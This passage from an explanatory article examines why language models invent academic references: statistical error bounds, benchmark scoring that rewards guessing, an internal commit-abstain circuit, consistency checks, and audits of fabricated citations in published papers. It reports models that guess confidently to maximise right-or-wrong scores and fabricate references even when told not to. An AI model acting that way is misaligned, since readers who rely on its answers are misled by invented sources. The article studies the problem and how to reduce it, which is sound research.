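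1. The model gives every accepted false text a probability above 1/|E|. Together these texts make up 10% of E, so the model writes one of them at least 10% of the time.
2. Accepted texts make up 80% of the source, so the model writes them at most 80% + δ of the time, and writes rejected texts at least 20% − δ of the time. Few of those can be valid, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, or |V|/|E| for all of them together. The rest are false.

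The error rate is therefore at least 30% − |V|/|E| − δ. With 1,000 false texts for every valid one and a δ of 1%, this minimum is 28.9%.

### What calibration means

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend the idea to statements. A model is calibrated if, for any probability *z*, the statements it writes with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source of the training data. Calibration does not require knowledge, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would be calibrated.

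The 2025 bound needs only a small δ, which is a weaker form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down would improve the model's fit to the training data.

### The singleton bound

A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton share is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that for *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

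error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The theorem assumes that:

- each question has one correct answer, apart from "I don't know", and this answer is a uniformly random choice from the possible ones, independent of the answers to other questions;
- there is only one way to write each answer;
- the training examples are independent draws from one source and contain no errors, though some may be "I don't know";
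- the questions put to the model come up with the same frequencies as in that source.

The bound is informative only if *m* and *N* are large and δ is small.

The share of training examples whose facts appear only once estimates the chance that the next example from the same source will contain a new fact. This works because a training example removed at random has that same chance of containing a fact found nowhere else in the data. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A calibrated model has to give unseen facts about as much probability as they have in the source, but it cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. The false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

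The original version by Kalai and Vempala has no questions. The model writes statements unprompted, and each training document contains at most one fact. The documents are again independent draws from one unchanging, error-free source. False statements must far outnumber facts, and every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. With a probability of at least 99%,

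error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of documents.

#### An example with invented counts

Suppose that the training data contain 100 million questions about papers, each with a reference as its answer.

| Times each work appears | Number of works | Number of references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 12 million |
| 4 | 7 million | 28 million |
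| 100 | 0.6 million | 60 million |

The singleton share is 12%, because 12 million of the 100 million references are to works that appear once. (Those works make up 61% of all the works, but the bound uses the share of references.) If every question has at least 1,000 wrong answers, 2/*m* is 0.2 percentage points. The term with *N* is 1.5 points. If δ is 1 point, subtracting all three from 12% gives an error rate of at least 9.3% under the 2025 bound.

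A narrow topic might have 1 million references, 600,000 of them to works that appear once. The term with *N* would then grow to 11.8 points because there are fewer examples. If the model is as well calibrated on this topic as it is overall, at least 47% of its answers would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than about the singleton share, so the lower bound on errors cannot be much higher in general. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which errors rose roughly in line with the singleton share. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its errors.

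### Do references fit the theory?

In a reference, an author's name makes certain topics and co-authors likely, the topic suggests a journal, and the year suggests a volume number. But these patterns only narrow the choice, so someone who knows an economist's field and usual co-authors still can't work out which titles that economist has published.

The original theorem has a version that allows for references being partly predictable. If some unseen statements are up to *r* times as likely to be true, and to occur, as the average one, the term with 300 grows by a factor of *r*. If there are a trillion false references for every real one and *r* is a million, the term is still only 0.03 percentage points, so partial predictability does little to weaken the bound.

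Repetition is a bigger problem for the theory. Kalai and Vempala themselves doubt that the singleton bound explains invented references. Even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few papers should appear only once in the training data, except perhaps in the first days after publication. Kalai likewise describes the estimate as small for paper references, a notorious source of hallucinations, in the abstract of his 2024 talk *When calibration goes awry*.

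This is an unmeasured expectation. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and they try to remove duplicates from it. The singleton share may also vary within a reference, since a title can appear in many documents while the page numbers appear in only one. If Kalai and Vempala are right, the singleton bound cannot explain why models fabricate citations to papers that appear five or ten times in the training data.

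Limited capacity is a possible alternative explanation. A model has a fixed number of parameters, which must store far more than references. The argument about judging references applies here too. If no setting of the parameters can separate real references from false ones, the misjudgement rate stays high however often each reference occurs in the training data. The model's error rate when generating references is then at least about twice the lowest misjudgement rate it could achieve.

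In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the smallest of a developer's models did worst, which favours limited capacity as the explanation. The singleton share depends on the training data, not the model's size, so it cannot account for the difference if all the models were trained on the same data. Niimi's results also fit limited capacity, because accuracy kept improving well past the point where a paper was no longer a singleton.

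### Objections, further training and abstention

Some researchers attribute hallucinations to models writing one token at a time, which can produce an opening that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so generating it token by token is statistically the same as generating it all at once. They accept that today's models may still produce openings they can't complete truthfully, because their computing power is limited.

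The bound applies to base models, and further training can weaken it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. When miscalibration (δ) is large, the bound no longer forces a model to make errors, but the model can still make them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Vempala (2025) argues that further training which penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing.

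Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. Let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

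error rate ≥ share of output not in the training data × (1 − *K*/(ε|U|))

If there are a million unseen statements for every fact and ε is 1%, the bracket equals 0.9999. In that case, nearly every statement the model makes that isn't in its training data is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

Their new bound also does not depend on the amount of training data. If unseen statements can differ in expected frequency, Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakens as the data grow and eventually no longer implies any errors, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate them.

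This result is less discouraging than it sounds. In this framework, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training data can produce, so a real paper that the source could never produce counts as false. The proof also assumes that the model has no information about which unseen statements are true, but Das and Srivastava point out that feedback on a model's output can supply such information.

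A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues disagree with headlines and papers that describe hallucinations as inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

Such a program does not contradict the theorem, because it is badly calibrated. In the example above, about 12% of questions concern works missing from the training data. Suppose the program says "I don't know" to these and answers the rest correctly. The source always gives a reference, so the program puts about 12 points of probability on an answer that the source never gives. That makes δ about 12 points, which cancels the singleton share and reduces the bound to zero or less. Claude Opus 4.8 abstained in this way in the biomedical test.

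### Narrow topics, recent works and famous papers

On a narrow topic, most relevant papers have few citations, so a model has had few chances to learn them. This could explain why specific prompts had higher fabrication rates in Buchanan's JEL experiments, but so could a shortage of papers. A chatbot asked for ten papers on a question that only six address can complete the list only with irrelevant or invented ones, even if it has learned all six perfectly. Still, rarity can cause fabrication without such a shortage. When Kalai and colleagues asked about the dissertation, the chatbots answered incorrectly even though they had to name only one work and it existed.

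Recent works have had less time to accumulate citations, and those published after a model's training cutoff are not in its training data. For works published in the last year or two before a model's release, the cutoff explains the errors at least as well as rarity does. Kalai and Vempala treat missing recent data as a separate cause of hallucination, because their theorem assumes a world that does not change. Rarity can explain why the failure rate in Xu and colleagues' benchmark starts rising with references dated soon after 2000, which is too early for a training cutoff to be the cause.

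Erdem's finance results cannot separate the effect of a paper's age from that of its citation count, because some papers on the new topics may have been too recent for the models' training data. Niimi's analysis does not separate the two either. A better test would compare papers of the same age with different citation counts, all published well before the training cutoff.

The real papers that chatbots suggest also tend to be famous. Niimi cites a 2025 study by Algaba and colleagues, who found that language models follow human citation habits but favour highly cited papers even more strongly. GPT-4.1's suggestions fit this finding, with a median of 818 citations even though Niimi had asked only for recent papers. If the fabricated papers were counted as having zero citations, the median for the real ones must be higher.

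Part of this bias arises because a model recalls famous papers more accurately. Suppose a chatbot tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and names a real paper in 90% of the famous cases and 30% of the obscure ones. Removing the papers that don't exist leaves 45 famous papers and 15 obscure ones, which raises the famous share from half to three quarters. The rest of the bias may come from the training data rather than from memory errors, because people cite famous papers more often and a model trained on their writing will do the same.

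Kalai and colleagues describe a related trade-off from other theoretical work. For many kinds of language, they write, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. A chatbot that cited only the best-known papers would rarely invent one, but it would be little help to an economist looking for the few studies of an unusual market.

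## Why models guess a source instead of saying they have none

A chatbot that can recall only six of the ten papers a user wants could list six and stop. In the finance and neurocritical care tests, the chatbots listed ten every time. The theory of pretraining explains why a base model writes false references, but developers train that model further before they release it, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests of language models reward guessing instead of stopping at what the model knows. Their article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises their 2025 preprint.

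### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a test asks for one paper on a narrow question, and the best reference the model can produce has a 60% chance of being real. Giving that reference earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

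Every question has at least one answer the grader would accept, and the number of plausible answers is finite. At least one of them must therefore have a chance above zero of being correct, so guessing that answer is better than abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the chance of being correct is *p* and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives

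expected score = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* works as a confidence threshold. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a reference with a 60% chance of being correct scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the 60% reference | Better choice |
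|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Give the reference |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Give the reference |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which must be a mistake, since its own formula gives 3. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Giving the reference then earns 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining.

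How confident a model should be before giving a reference depends on how much harm a false one would do. An economist who looks up every reference loses a minute or two on a false one, so a low threshold is fine. If a false citation would hurt a lawyer 99 times as much as a real one would help, the threshold should be 99%. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't settle whether a model should give a reference that has a 60% chance of being real.

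A model that abstains more can still score lower under a penalty for wrong answers. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests and fabricated 10.2% of the time, so at most 37.7% of its responses named a real paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier 76.6% of the time and fabricated 13.0% of the time. If only fabrications count as wrong, Sonnet scores higher whether the penalty is 0 or 9 points. Opus could overtake it only if the penalty exceeded about 14 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 93%.

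### Ten benchmarks and a proposed repair

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The benchmarks include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

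The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Answering "I don't know" could therefore score lower than giving an answer with an invented reference.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect result.

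Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how accuracy can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without telling them to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Scoring stated? | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
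| o4-mini | Yes, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the statement, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With the statement, GPT-5-mini guessed too and overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Only about one in eleven of those guesses was correct, since they added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. GPT-5-mini was therefore more useful to people who need facts when it left most of those questions unanswered.

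In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose adding to the question itself an instruction to answer only above a confidence of *t*, along with the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better if the penalty is high, and a model that guesses more readily scores better if it is low. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust and do well in both cases.

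They also want these instructions added to the benchmarks that developers already use, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

#### Stated penalties in practice

Kalai and colleagues tried the instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, again with SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

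The SimpleQA results suggest that an instruction such as "cite a paper only if you are 90% sure it exists" will make a model more cautious, but that many of the references it still gives will be less than 90% likely to exist. The chatbots that Seifi and Seyfi tested fabricated references despite being told not to.

#### Objections and adoption

The argument shows that guessing maximises a score, but not that the scores made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use benchmark results when choosing data, training methods and which model to release, which is plausible, but their experiments change the prompt, not the training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often each invents a reference. Applying the argument to citations also requires assuming that models that learn to guess on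 exam questions will guess at references too, because none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test references.

Developers can also penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for leaderboards to change. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the biomedical requests, so companies can evidently release a model that abstains even when leaderboards score answers only as right or wrong.

The scheme works poorly for lists of references. In the preprint, an answer containing any falsehood counts as an error. If ten references each have an independent 95% chance of being real, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are. Under a threshold of 75%, the model should then withhold the whole list, although a reader would probably want it. A benchmark for citations would need to score each reference separately and give some credit for a short list.

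Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to everyday use. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining also leave out hedged answers, such as "I think Espey surveyed these estimates, but check the year". Adding search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds no suitable paper, an invented one still has a better chance of being marked correct under right-or-wrong grading than "I found nothing", which has no chance.

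Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a penalty already in use. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They suggest also stating this rule in the prompt. With this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct, so a reference with a 60% chance of being real would still be worth giving.

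### Answering and abstaining inside a model

Incentives may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families.

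The questions came from three benchmarks, 1,000 from each. Some could not be answered, either because nobody knows the answer or because the text supplied with the question lacked the necessary information.

#### Measuring the choice before the first word

Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it computes a raw score for every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then calculated

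margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, its top answering token was about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as likely as its top abstaining token.

The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In randomly chosen pairs with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it was still positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. In those cases the model had some internal sign that the question was unanswerable, but answered anyway.

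#### Finding the parts responsible

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that processes the result. Every head and block adds to a running total, which the model uses to compute its token scores. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore split the margin into contributions from separate parts of the model.

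To find the parts that mattered, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one, from fully closed (0) to fully open (1). They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. Most gates moved in the direction of the added pressure. The few parts whose gates did not make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of the parts, depending on the model.

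They labelled parts that stayed open "commitment-promoting" and parts that stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The commitment-promoting parts tended to come earlier in the stack. On their account, the push towards answering builds up first, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

#### What the interventions changed

Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by amplifying the output of each group. The table shows the average results across the ten models for amplification of up to three times.

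| Parts amplified | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Both groups had the expected effect in all ten models. But the rates of wrongly answering and wrongly declining moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount, so amplifying the abstention-promoting parts made the models more reluctant to answer without making them better at telling which questions to decline. For someone asking for references, the equivalent would be fewer invented papers but also fewer real ones.

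Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts to ten times their normal output nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the models still answered unanswerable questions even when the abstention-promoting parts were amplified to a thousand times their normal output.

Removing parts showed that their labels are only a rough guide to what they do. Removing the abstention-promoting parts flipped 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, as the label would suggest. But removing the commitment-promoting parts also made the models answer more, contrary to the label, with 31.7% of decisions flipping towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting parts help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and the margin did separate the two kinds much less well without them.

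The more practical result came from a small separate program trained to read the circuit's activity, with the models left unchanged. From that activity alone, the program correctly decided whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. An identical program that read the same number of randomly chosen parts outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time.

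Most of the gain came from a drop in needless abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply a much smaller drop in answers to unanswerable questions, from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

#### From unanswerable questions to invented references

None of these tests involved references, and the results may not carry over directly. First, a request for papers on the gasoline elasticity has an answer, even if the model can't recall it, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Second, they measured the choice before the first token, which suits a question with a single answer. A model asked for ten papers may begin with three real ones and face the same choice again before the fourth, and the margin at the start of the answer is weak evidence about that later choice.

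The models were also small. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the work on two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the program again did better than the models' own margins. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run the same test on GPT-5 or Claude, because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that found circuits in language models for recognising entities, such as people, and traced hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. A question about a well-known researcher's lesser-known paper might cause such a misfire, and so an invented reference, because the name is familiar but the title is not. This would fit the fact that three chatbots each gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation when his team asked for it, but nobody examined the circuits in those chatbots to check.

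### Can a model tell that a reference is invented?

If a model has some internal sign that it lacks an answer, it might be able to recognise an invented reference when asked. Xu and colleagues tested this with the 13 models from their benchmark. They showed each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of published papers, one at a time, and asked whether each one was valid.

The models were correct 38% of the time on average. ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but only because it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references along with all 50 invalid ones. GPT-5 scored 36%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 27%. Xu and colleagues had switched on search and step-by-step reasoning for this test, but, as in their main benchmark, the search setting may not have worked.

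A score of 27% is surprisingly bad. A model with no information about the references would get about half of them right, whether it guessed at random or gave the same verdict every time. With 100 references, chance alone would rarely produce a score below 40%, so something must have pushed the verdicts in the wrong direction.

The choice of references could be part of the reason. In the audit, people traced 1,301 real works that CiteVerifier had flagged as doubtful. If the 50 valid references came from that group, they were unusually hard to find and may have looked odd. Of the 739 invalid references found in the audit, 136 were corrupted citations to real works. A model that recognised the real work behind one of these might have called it valid and been marked wrong. The test shows that these models judged difficult references from published papers poorly, but it probably underestimates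 how well they would judge a typical list.

#### Asking again instead of asking for a verdict

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Only the disagreement between the answers revealed that the model was guessing.

The same approach can work for references. Kalai and colleagues cite several works that detect hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions, including *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai, 2024). To check a suspect title, for example, one could ask the model several times, in separate conversations, who wrote the paper.

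Suppose a model is given the title of a famous paper and names the correct authors 90% of the time. Two separate answers will then agree at least 81% of the time. If the title is invented and the model guesses evenly among 20 plausible sets of authors, two answers will agree only 5% of the time.

The best figures here come from general factual questions, not references. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

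| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, which already left about a third of the questions unanswered. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would reject it for all four.

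#### Why the two results are compatible

Xu and colleagues asked for a verdict, which a model can base on how a reference looks, but an invented reference looks much like a real one. Asking who wrote a paper requires the model to supply a detail it may not have. Repeating the question shows whether the model's probability is concentrated on one answer or spread over many, which a single verdict does not reveal. The judge in the SimpleQA experiment also had an easier job, because it only had to compare two answers, not know which was true.

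A consistency check also depends on the references, and it works best when the model has just invented them and has no stable details to go with them. This fits the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, in which real references recurred more often than invalid ones. The references in their judging test, however, came from published papers, and some of the invalid ones may have been in the models' training data.

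Consistency measures how familiar a model is with a paper, so it is a poor test for obscure ones. A model can name different authors each time it is asked about the same real paper, so a check that required matching author lists would reject many real works. Asking only for the first author would be safer, since Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled first authors more reliably than co-authors.

The opposite failure occurs when a false reference appears often in the training data. "The art of writing a scientific article" is a paper Elsevier invented as a formatting example, and other papers have cited it. A model trained on those papers might credit it to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton every time, so the reference would pass any consistency check.

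## Fabricated references in papers, reports and court filings

A fabricated reference can only reach a model's training data if someone has published it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao and colleagues (a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian) checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers to find out how often that happens. The papers came from arXiv, which hosts preprints in mathematics, physics and computing; bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints; SSRN; and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. From PubMed Central they took a random 10% of recent papers.

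### The excess over the old error rate

Zhao and colleagues first searched for the titles in an index built from the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic references, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar reduced that share further.

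An unmatched reference may still be to a real work, so Zhao and colleagues don't call any single reference fabricated. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat that level as their method's error rate and count only the excess since then as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were fabricated.

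| Collection | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |

The monthly estimates add up to 12,738. The PubMed Central estimate must already be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive, because the sample has only about 280,000 references in an average month, and 0.27% of that is less than 800. Nearly two thirds of the total therefore comes from the PubMed Central estimate.

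The data end in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued for the last four months of the year. This gave 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, or about 12,200 a month. The total counts every appearance of a reference, so an invented one can be counted in a preprint and again in the journal version.

Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because their matching tolerates misspelt titles. It also accepts a title that several papers on Google Scholar cite, even when nobody can find the work, so the article that Elsevier invented as a formatting example could pass. But the estimate could be too high. The old error rate corrects only for errors whose rate has stayed constant. If authors now cite more works that databases are slow to index, such as very recent preprints, the excess will grow without any fabrication.

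### What the SSRN figure shows about economics

SSRN has by far the highest rate, and many economists post working papers there. But it also hosts papers in law, the humanities and the other social sciences. Zhao and colleagues use it to represent social science as a whole and give no separate rate for economics. If, hypothetically, economics supplied 40% of the SSRN references, its rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.8%.

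The August figure may also be based on few papers. If 767 references are 1.91% of the total, SSRN had only about 40,000 references that month. At SSRN's average of 64 references per paper, that is roughly 630 papers, so a handful with many fabricated references could noticeably change the rate.

The increase occurred mostly in papers with a small share of unmatched references, so Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few very bad papers are responsible. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, which seems to have more papers with many unmatched references than the other collections, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points.

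Averaged over all SSRN papers, the second increase adds at least 1 percentage point to the unmatched share (2.0 × 50%), and the first adds at most 0.74 points (7.4 × 10%). The worst papers therefore contributed more than the mildly affected ones, although they were much rarer. This makes SSRN's average a poor guide to its typical working paper.

### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Authors who cited unmatched works had published less than authors of other papers from the same field and period. Before 2023, the affected papers' last authors had 73.2% fewer publications on SSRN, about 62% fewer on arXiv and bioRxiv, and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so the last author may not be the most senior, but Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns for other positions. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of unmatched citations.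 An inexperienced author is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, and one working alone has no co-author who might notice it.

By 2025, these authors had largely caught up in output, and their productivity on SSRN had grown 3.13 times as much as the comparison group's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots help inexperienced or careless researchers write many papers. Selection probably explains part of the growth, though, because anyone who had no papers before 2023 and posted one in 2025 necessarily became more productive.

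Zhao and colleagues also looked at the author names in fabricated references on arXiv. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. The researchers they did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in comparable real references. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common. Well-known names appear most often in training data, so a model is more likely to attach one to an invented title.

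The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If chatbots suggested many of these too, they may redistribute far more credit through real references than through invented ones. This is harder to establish, because inexperienced authors may cite famous work more often even without a chatbot.

### What screening lets through

arXiv's moderators turn away unsuitable submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found an excess rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. They estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions still end up on arXiv. The other 21.2% were kept out mainly because papers with invented references tend to have other faults as well.

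To see whether journals remove fabricated references, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references. The comparison leaves out every preprint that journals rejected, so this figure is not the share of all fabricated references that journals miss. It may also count some real but unindexed works, which an editor would have no reason to remove.

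A journal's standing offers only limited protection against fabricated references. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but among the rest they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

### A much lower count in *The Lancet*

Topaz and colleagues, who ran the biomedical test of 26 models, also audited published papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they examined about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

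Fabricated references appeared in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase overall. The "12-fold" increase in many headlines refers to the number of fabricated references, which rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Most of the affected papers (2,564 of the 2,810) had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

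One in 277 papers (0.36%) can't be compared directly with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues report for PubMed Central, because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of references. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% corresponds to about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is about 27 times the rate in *The Lancet*.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
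|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10% sample of PubMed Central, 2020–2025 | Open-access part of PubMed Central, 2023 to February 2026 |
| References covered | All academic references | Those with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts | Excess of unmatched references over the level before chatbots | Individual references found in none of four databases |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 1,400 (August 2025) | 51.3 (end of 2025) |

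The most important difference is probably the references covered. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* reports that only 97.1 million of 125.6 million references had a PubMed identifier, and that Topaz and colleagues excluded the rest. A reader commenting beneath Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that this exclusion misses most fabrications. Publishers or PubMed Central probably add the identifiers by matching each reference to a PubMed record. An invented reference has no record, so it would receive an identifier only if they matched it to the wrong paper.

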